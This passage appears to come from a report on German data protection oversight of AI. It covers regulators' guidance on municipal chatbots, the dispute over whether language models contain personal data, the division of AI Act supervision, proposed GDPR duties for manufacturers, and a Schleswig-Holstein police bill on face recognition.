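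For everything else, the town needs a legal basis for each processing step, and the more deeply the use affects residents, the more likely the town is to need a specific law. It should also find out whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The DSK conceded that users generally cannot influence the training, but still expected them to ensure that faults in it do not affect their own processing.

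The chatbot may not make decisions that have legal effect for a resident. If a resident asks to pay her charges in instalments because she is ill, an employee has to decide, and must have the time, staff and information to depart from the chatbot's draft. Simply signing the draft is not enough. German law allows an authority to fully automate an official decision only where the law expressly permits automation and leaves the authority no discretion.

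The DSK prefers closed systems, in which the data stay in a sealed-off environment, only a small group has access and the provider does not use the entries for training. In an open system, the town loses control of what the employee types, which may appear in answers to other users or go to countries outside the EU. If the system can search the internet, it may also add information about the resident that the town never asked for.

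The town needs documents from the provider that let it explain the system to residents. It should choose a product that does not train on its letters and lets employees decide whether to keep their own history of entries. Residents must be able to have data corrected and deleted. The DSK suggested correcting the data or retraining the model, and said that filtering the output does not generally count as deletion because the model may still hold the data. The data protection officer should take part in all this, and the town should check whether to involve the staff council.

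#### Setting it up

If the town runs the chatbot on its own servers only for its own purposes, it is normally the sole controller. If it rents a cloud service, the provider often acts on its behalf, and the two need a contract that says so. They may be jointly responsible if the provider helps determine the purposes and means.

The town then issues instructions on who may use the chatbot and for what, preferably with examples of permitted and forbidden uses. The DSK assumed that employees in many offices were already using AI on their own initiative. It also wanted organisations to train staff and give them work accounts so that they need not register privately. Before starting, the town checks how risky the processing is. The DSK expected that AI applications would often require a full impact assessment.

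#### Using it

In daily work the employee has to be careful with personal data, especially sensitive data such as the resident's illness, both in what she enters and in what the model produces. She can ask for a draft about payment by instalments without entering the name or the diagnosis, and add both afterwards if the letter needs them. She must check the result for errors and discrimination. Digitalakademie BW (2024) quotes the guidance's warning that incorrect results about people can make the processing unlawful. If the draft contains a false claim that the resident missed a payment last year, and the employee sends it, the town has a legal problem.

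A town can correct an error about a resident in a letter or its own file, but it cannot retrain another organisation's model, so in practice the resident's right to correction may depend on the supplier. The DSK addressed the makers of AI products only indirectly, hoping that its advice on choosing products would influence how they build them. The same difficulty arises with the training data. The authorities had sent OpenAI about 120 questions and were still examining ChatGPT when they published the checklist, and a town has far less leverage than they do. The guidance works best for matters the town controls, such as what employees enter, who makes decisions and who checks the draft.

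### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The authorities disagreed on whether large language models store personal data, which determines how far these duties reach. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that the models do not. Training breaks text into fragments and turns the relations between them into numbers, so on this view the finished model holds no record of any individual, and storing it is not processing under the GDPR. The commissioner concluded that residents can demand access, correction or deletion for the surrounding system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. On the same view, unlawful training is a matter for the developer and does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

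The ULD took a different position in its 2025 report. It rejected the blanket assumption that language models contain no personal data, and said that if a model was trained on personal data, one should assume that information about that data remains in it. It based this on how models represent information and on experiments in which researchers had extracted training data from them. It added that training a model to follow rules does not reliably stop it from disclosing such data. The ULD concluded that an organisation must observe data protection law when it uses a model or passes one on, even if it does not intend to enter personal data. Filters may reduce the risk enough for lawful use.

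Hansen is not known to have commented separately on the Hamburg thesis. She had raised the question in Oslo a year before the paper, on a slide headed "AI Model – personal data?" that linked to a 2018 article by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Lilian Edwards and the computer scientist Reuben Binns about attacks that recover personal data from trained models.

The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion in December 2024 that the Irish authority had requested in September. According to the ULD, the board wants authorities to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering how likely it is that someone could identify a person and whether queries can extract personal data. Unlawful training can affect whether later use is lawful, depending on the case, unless the developer has demonstrably made the model anonymous. On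 legitimate interest, the board set out a three-step test that considers what the people affected could expect and measures to reduce the risk.

The ULD saw its view confirmed, which is fair on Hamburg's general exemption. But the board did not decide that every model trained on personal data contains personal data. The ULD's starting assumption is somewhat stricter than examining each case without a presumption either way.

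The dispute matters most to the town if it downloads a model and runs it on its own server. Under the Hamburg thesis, storing the model does not count as processing personal data, but typing in a resident's name does. In the ULD's view, the town may already be processing strangers' data by storing the model, and a deletion request could extend to the model itself. The extraction experiments support the ULD against a blanket denial that models contain personal data, although one successful attack does not show that a given person's data can be recovered from a given model. The town can hardly check this itself because, as the ULD acknowledged, often only the provider knows what the training data contained.

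### Documents, developers and auditors in 2025

In June 2025 the DSK issued 28 pages of guidance on technical and organisational measures for AI systems, succeeding its 2019 position paper. The ULD says it played a leading part in developing the DSK's AI positions in 2019 and an active part in the new text. The guidance now divides the life cycle of an AI system into design, development, introduction, and operation with monitoring. It addresses makers as well as operators because, according to the ULD, development teams had sent the ULD many enquiries. Operators can show the guidance to their suppliers, but it does not bind suppliers.

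Guidance from October 2025 covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before it answers. When a town employee enters a question, the system searches a collection, such as the town's by-laws and standard letters, and passes the relevant passages to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. This can be an alternative to retraining the model. If a charge changes, the town replaces the by-law. The next draft can then contain the right amount, and the employee can check it against the source.

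The method makes it easier to correct anything in the collection, but it doesn't change what the model learned earlier, and the model can still misread the passage it receives. It also creates a new risk, because if the town adds residents' files, a question from the waste department might bring up a social worker's note. The ULD reported that it had pressed for transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the rights of the people affected during the drafting.

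In November 2024 the ULD also began a series of meetings called "Frag' für 'nen Freund" ("Asking for a friend"), at which companies and public bodies can ask questions about AI. The name reflects organisations' fear that an enquiry might lead the ULD to take measures against them, although the ULD needed to hear about their difficulties. It had held five meetings by the end of 2025. Participants often asked how much training their employees needed and whether they were allowed to train AI on data they already held, which is a question of purpose limitation.

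The ULD and the state's court of auditors were meanwhile preparing a guide for auditing AI systems, due in spring 2026. It combines the GDPR, the AI Act and criteria for trustworthy AI, and starts by clarifying whether an application is an AI system. Its main criteria include five of the six goals from 2015, alongside effectiveness and value for money. The sixth goal, transparency, is in a second group of cross-cutting criteria, along with fairness.

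## The AI Act, makers' duties and police AI, 2025–2026

Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and it still had not chosen them while the ULD and the court of auditors were preparing their audit guide. Hansen's office was therefore supervising the personal data in AI systems without knowing whether it would also supervise the systems themselves.

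The Act treats AI much as EU law treats lifts or toys. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market must reduce the system's risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. Organisations that use the system have fewer duties. A market surveillance authority checks compliance and can demand documents or have a system withdrawn. The GDPR still applies.

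### Who supervises AI in Germany

Article 74(8) requires each member state to choose its data protection authorities, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. In 2025 Germany's digital ministry drafted a law that gave this task to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for telecommunications, energy, post and railways.

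There is a good case for one central supervisor. If AI law is product safety law, a manufacturer should be able to have its product judged once, under one reading of the rules, for the whole country. Germany's 17 state data protection authorities do not always agree. Hamburg and the ULD, for example, had disagreed over whether language models contain personal data. The ministry also wanted to remove obstacles to innovation, and it noted in its draft that data protection authorities concentrate primarily on fundamental rights.

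The state authorities protested in a joint press release on 4 September 2025, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025). They objected that the draft excluded them precisely because they protect fundamental rights, in a field where those rights are most at risk. They added that they had always had to weigh data protection against other rights, including the freedom of science and of business. They did not ask to supervise all AI and were content with the AI Act's division of work. The release quotes only the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, and does not name Hansen. It appeared in the name of her office, among others, so it is evidence of a shared position but not of anything she said herself.

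Article 74(8) allows the task to go to the data protection authorities or to an equally independent alternative. Kamp therefore went too far in arguing that the German legislature could not give it to anyone else because European law had already given it to the data protection authorities. The better question is whether the alternative Germany chose is independent enough.

The resulting act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) of 22 July 2026, makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority unless the act provides otherwise. It also sets up a separate chamber inside the agency for the uses covered by Article 74(8). The chamber may not take instructions, and agency staff who work for it answer only to its members. But its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who also run the agency itself,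 an authority within a federal ministry's remit, whereas a data protection commissioner has no such second job. The chamber also may not examine whether the police met the legal conditions for ordering a particular face search.

The states got what they wanted on the supervision of their own AI use. The September release had called it unconstitutional for a federal agency to supervise AI that state authorities use for genuine state tasks. Under the final act, authorities designated by state law supervise the AI that state and municipal bodies use.

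| System | Supervisor under the AI Act | Supervisor for personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Software with which a company in Kiel ranks job applicants | Federal Network Agency | ULD |
| A bank's own model for deciding on loans | BaFin, the federal financial regulator | ULD, if the bank is based in the state |
| Software with which the federal police assess suspects | The chamber in the Federal Network Agency | Federal data protection commissioner |
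| A town's chatbot, or face recognition used by the state police | Authority named by Schleswig-Holstein | ULD |

For the state police, Schleswig-Holstein is still bound by Article 74(8), which makes the ULD an obvious choice. In her annual report on 2025, written before the act, Hansen called the states' part undecided and expected a decision in 2026 on whether the commissioners would get the task. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the state has named the ULD. Hansen was firm in the report that the commissioners will go on supervising personal data in AI under the GDPR, whoever enforces the AI Act.

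Recent EU laws on other subjects had been simpler for her. The Data Act, which governs data from connected products, and the regulation on political advertising both assign tasks directly to data protection authorities, without requiring a German law. Under the advertising regulation, these tasks include checking what advertisers disclose about using AI to target voters. Both laws took effect in autumn 2025, and the ULD had to take on the work with its existing staff.

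Dividing supervision can leave several authorities responsible for one system. If a private company sells face recognition to the state police, the federal chamber would presumably examine the maker, the state's authority the police, and the ULD the data. To limit this problem, the act provides for a coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency and a central complaints office that forwards each case to the responsible authority. This helps citizens who do not know where to complain, but it does not ensure that the three authorities agree about the system.

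### The manufacturer gap

The AI Act matters to Hansen for a second reason, as a precedent. Her report on 2025 called the GDPR's treatment of manufacturers a design flaw and made an argument for changing it that can be set out in five steps:

1. Article 25 GDPR places the duty of data protection by design on the controller.
2. The controller typically uses finished products and services, so their makers decide much of the design.
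3. Controllers who ask makers detailed questions have difficulty getting the information they need to manage risks and prove compliance.
4. The GDPR merely says that makers should be "encouraged" to consider data protection, and the market has not produced adequate products by itself.
5. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act impose design and documentation duties on makers directly, so EU law can do the same for data protection.

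A case elsewhere in the report illustrates the second step, although the ULD did not use it for this purpose. Many authorities in Schleswig-Holstein process traffic offences with a program called owi21. In the version the ULD examined, officials could not manually delete a case or a single wrong entry within one. The program deleted data automatically six months after a case closed. The ULD held that an authority may not refuse a justified deletion request because its software cannot carry it out, and that authorities should not use a program that prevents them from handling such requests lawfully. This is legally sound, but every authority that uses the program has the same problem, and only whoever maintains the software can solve it properly.

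The fifth step rests mainly on the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027. The Act covers products that can connect to a network, and requires their makers to design them securely, deal with vulnerabilities and normally supply updates for at least five years. Its requirements include confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three older goals in Hansen's scheme, and data minimisation, because surplus data are a security risk. Makers must also document the design and tell customers how to put the product into service safely and how to remove user data when they retire it.

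The ULD called these cybersecurity provisions gifts to data protection, but they do not require that a bank can explain a refused loan or that the applicant can contest it. The ULD also warned that a security measure can be unlawful, for instance if it intrudes on employees. This strengthens Hansen's case for a separate duty in the GDPR, because security law will not ensure transparency or intervenability.

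#### What it would cost makers

Hansen's office expected little extra paperwork for makers that must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act anyway, but gave no figure. The claim is plausible for a company that already has to describe which data its product stores and where. One maker could then write a standard description for thousands of customers to reuse in their records of processing and impact assessments. Each customer now has to investigate the same product separately.

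The ULD also wanted makers to build data protection into the product itself, which costs more than documentation. How much more depends on what they have to build. Adding a working delete function to owi21 is ordinary programming, while removing one person's data from a trained language model is still a research problem. Either cost would burden a small firm more than a large one, and makers would pass some of it on to customers in the price.

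Overlapping laws also save AI providers less work than they appear to. Many organisations rent a chatbot as an online service, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not generally cover services that are not part of a product. Providers of such services would therefore have less existing documentation to reuse, though those that process data on a customer's behalf already have some duties under the GDPR.

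A harder objection of principle is that data protection law depends on purposes, and the maker of a general language model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters about waste charges or to assess asylum claims. The maker can describe the model and supply controls, but it cannot judge whether an unknown use is lawful. A workable duty would have to cover what the product can do, such as export, correct and delete data, and leave decisions about its use to the controller. Hansen's proposal is compatible with this, because she wanted products that controllers can use lawfully without complicated workarounds and did not propose to release controllers from their own duties.

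The idea has political support. The federal and state governments agreed in late 2025 to press in Brussels for a GDPR that makes manufacturers and providers of standard products responsible, on the model of the two newer laws. On 12 December the DSK endorsed that aim in a resolution, *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), subtitled "IT-Hersteller in die Verantwortung nehmen!" ("Make IT manufacturers responsible!"). The DSK had first recommended such duties in its 2019 evaluation of the GDPR, according to the law firm Covington's *German government proposes GDPR reform to shift responsibility to manufacturers* (2026). A government that wants less bureaucracy for users and an authority that wants better products can both support this aim, but they may disagree once the clause is drafted.

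### AI and the digital omnibus

The DSK adopted a second resolution on the same day, *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), subtitled "Rechtssicherheit und Innovation gehen Hand in Hand" ("Legal certainty and innovation go hand in hand"). In it, the DSK welcomed in principle the European Commission's wish for more legal certainty in AI and agreed that the development, training and operation of AI need their own data protection rules. The vote was 16 to none with one abstention, according to the minutes of the DSK (2025), but it is not clear from the count how Hansen's office voted. The draft grew out of a paper from Lower Saxony on the rights of the people affected. In the final text, the DSK seeks "functionally equivalent" safeguards that are practicable and maintain the standard of protection. This could help where data cannot be deleted from a model as it can from a database, although much would depend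 on who decides what counts as equivalent.

The resolution responded to the digital omnibus, a Commission proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend several digital laws at once, including the GDPR. One clause would confirm that developers can process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, the legal basis that Hansen had questioned in Oslo in 2023. Another would permit some sensitive data that remain in a training set despite precautions.

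The proposed change to the definition of personal data troubled her office most. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes, keep the key and send the records to an AI company. If the company could not realistically identify the patients, the records would fall outside the GDPR while the company held them, but the GDPR would still bind the hospital.

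The European Commission had economic reasons for wanting data to move more easily. Its *Strategie für eine Datenunion* (2025), published on the same day as the omnibus, argued that the EU needs large amounts of high-quality data to build strong AI models and stay competitive. IHK München's *Reformimpulse zur Stärkung von Wettbewerb und Innovation im Kontext Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a paper from the Munich chamber of commerce, described considerable legal uncertainty for companies that develop or use AI and called for targeted changes to remove as much of it as possible. A company that receives only coded records can reasonably want to know whether the GDPR applies to it.

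Hansen's report said that the Commission may only have meant to clarify the law by adopting findings of the European Court of Justice, but that if so, it had failed, because the new definition does not match the court's rulings. The report does not explain the mismatch. One likely difference is that the court has treated data as personal when a company passes them to someone who can identify the person, whereas under the Commission's text, a possible later recipient does not make the data personal for the company that holds them.

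Her objection was therefore partly about certainty, which the Commission had promised. The court has spent years interpreting the existing definition. Under a new one, those rulings might no longer apply, and courts would have to rebuild part of the case law. The DSK likewise called this a fundamental change and denied that the proposal consisted mainly of editorial and minor adjustments. The definition could also affect the dispute between Hamburg and the ULD. A town that cannot extract anybody's data from a language model on its server might argue that, for the town, the model contains no personal data.

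Hansen was open to changing the GDPR but objected to reopening it in a hurried procedure that left no room to discuss side effects. She preferred the digital fitness check, the Commission's wider review of how its digital laws work together, where the ULD wanted to raise makers' duties and the protection of children's data. The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, likewise supported measured and targeted changes to the GDPR.

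The omnibus was still a proposal at that point. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the European Parliament and the member states have agreed on its data protection part, or whether the new definition is still in it.

### The police bill in Schleswig-Holstein

Hansen's last major dispute over AI was with her state's government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Greens. In 2025 the interior ministry drafted a police bill that would allow live face recognition in public places, after-the-fact searches for a face using data from the internet, and automated analysis of police data. It would also allow cameras whose software detects suspicious behaviour and follows a person from one camera to the next.

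The AI Act leaves open whether the state should have these powers. It generally bans the police from using live face recognition to identify people in public, but lets member states pass laws allowing narrow exceptions, such as finding a kidnapped person or averting an imminent threat to life. It also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which limits how the police could do the second kind of search.

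The ULD's basic objection was that most of the people affected would have given the police no reason to examine them. It asked whether such powers were proportionate and found that the ministry's explanations did not show they were needed. The problem grows with the number of people scanned. If cameras at a station compared 50,000 faces a day with a wanted list and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the police would receive 50 false alarms a day. A more accurate system would produce fewer false alarms but would still have to scan everyone.

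The government cited an increase in knife attacks as a reason for the bill. Parliament first debated it on 6 May 2026 and sent it to committee (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *„Wie aus einem dystopischen Science-Fiction-Film“*, on the news site netzpolitik.org). The interior minister, Magdalena Finke, said the government had weighed every measure with the greatest care. She did not want to buy the analysis software from the American company Palantir and would have preferred a European product. Birte Glißmann, a Christian Democrat, acknowledged that the state was becoming safer but said some people did not feel safe enough. She argued that software that spots unusual behaviour would let the police respond at once.

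In an opinion quoted by Schwarzbeck, Hansen's office, the ULD, said it could not see how the measures planned in response to the knife attacks would help to reduce such attacks. It also found the case for live identification and data analysis too abstract. Some of the tools might help, since a camera that recognises a fight could bring officers sooner, but that would justify cameras only at places with a record of violence. The police can already film crime hotspots where, for example, life, limb or freedom is at risk. The bill would also let them film where there is any danger to public safety and, in some places, where significant administrative offences are expected.

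The same opinion recommended limiting filming to cases where especially important interests are threatened and setting higher thresholds for the seriousness and frequency of offences. Florian Becker, a professor of public law in Kiel, also criticised the lower thresholds and observed that automated behaviour analysis multiplies how much the police can watch. That increase is the strongest reason to treat adding such software to an existing camera as a new power.

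In July the coalition made the bill stricter while the committee awaited written opinions from experts. Schwarzbeck (2026) reported in *Schwarz-Grün will dich beim Autofahren filmen* that an amendment would let the police film drivers and use software to detect whether they are holding a phone. The police would film openly and normally in spot checks, but could keep cameras permanently at places with particularly many recorded offences. The coalition hoped to save lives by making drivers obey the rules. This use is easier to defend than general behaviour detection, because the offence is specific and an officer can check the picture, but the cameras would still film every driver and passenger who passes.

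The same amendment would remove automated data analysis from the measures on which the government must report to parliament. The ULD already doubted that this power was needed, and the change would make it harder to evaluate the power later. The ULD's own checks cannot easily replace such reports. It must sample certain covert police measures at least every two years, but the sample it planned to examine in 2026 came from measures carried out in 2023.

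The coalition was less united by autumn. Jan Kürschner, the Greens' home affairs spokesman, had supported the plans in May. In *Grünen-Politiker über Polizeigesetzpläne*, an interview of 6 October with Geißlinger (2026), he rejected the accusation from a working group in his own party that the bill led to a surveillance state. But he said its face recognition clause went too far and wanted a better solution. The bill was then still before parliament, whose term ends in spring 2027. It is unconfirmed whether parliament has voted on it since.
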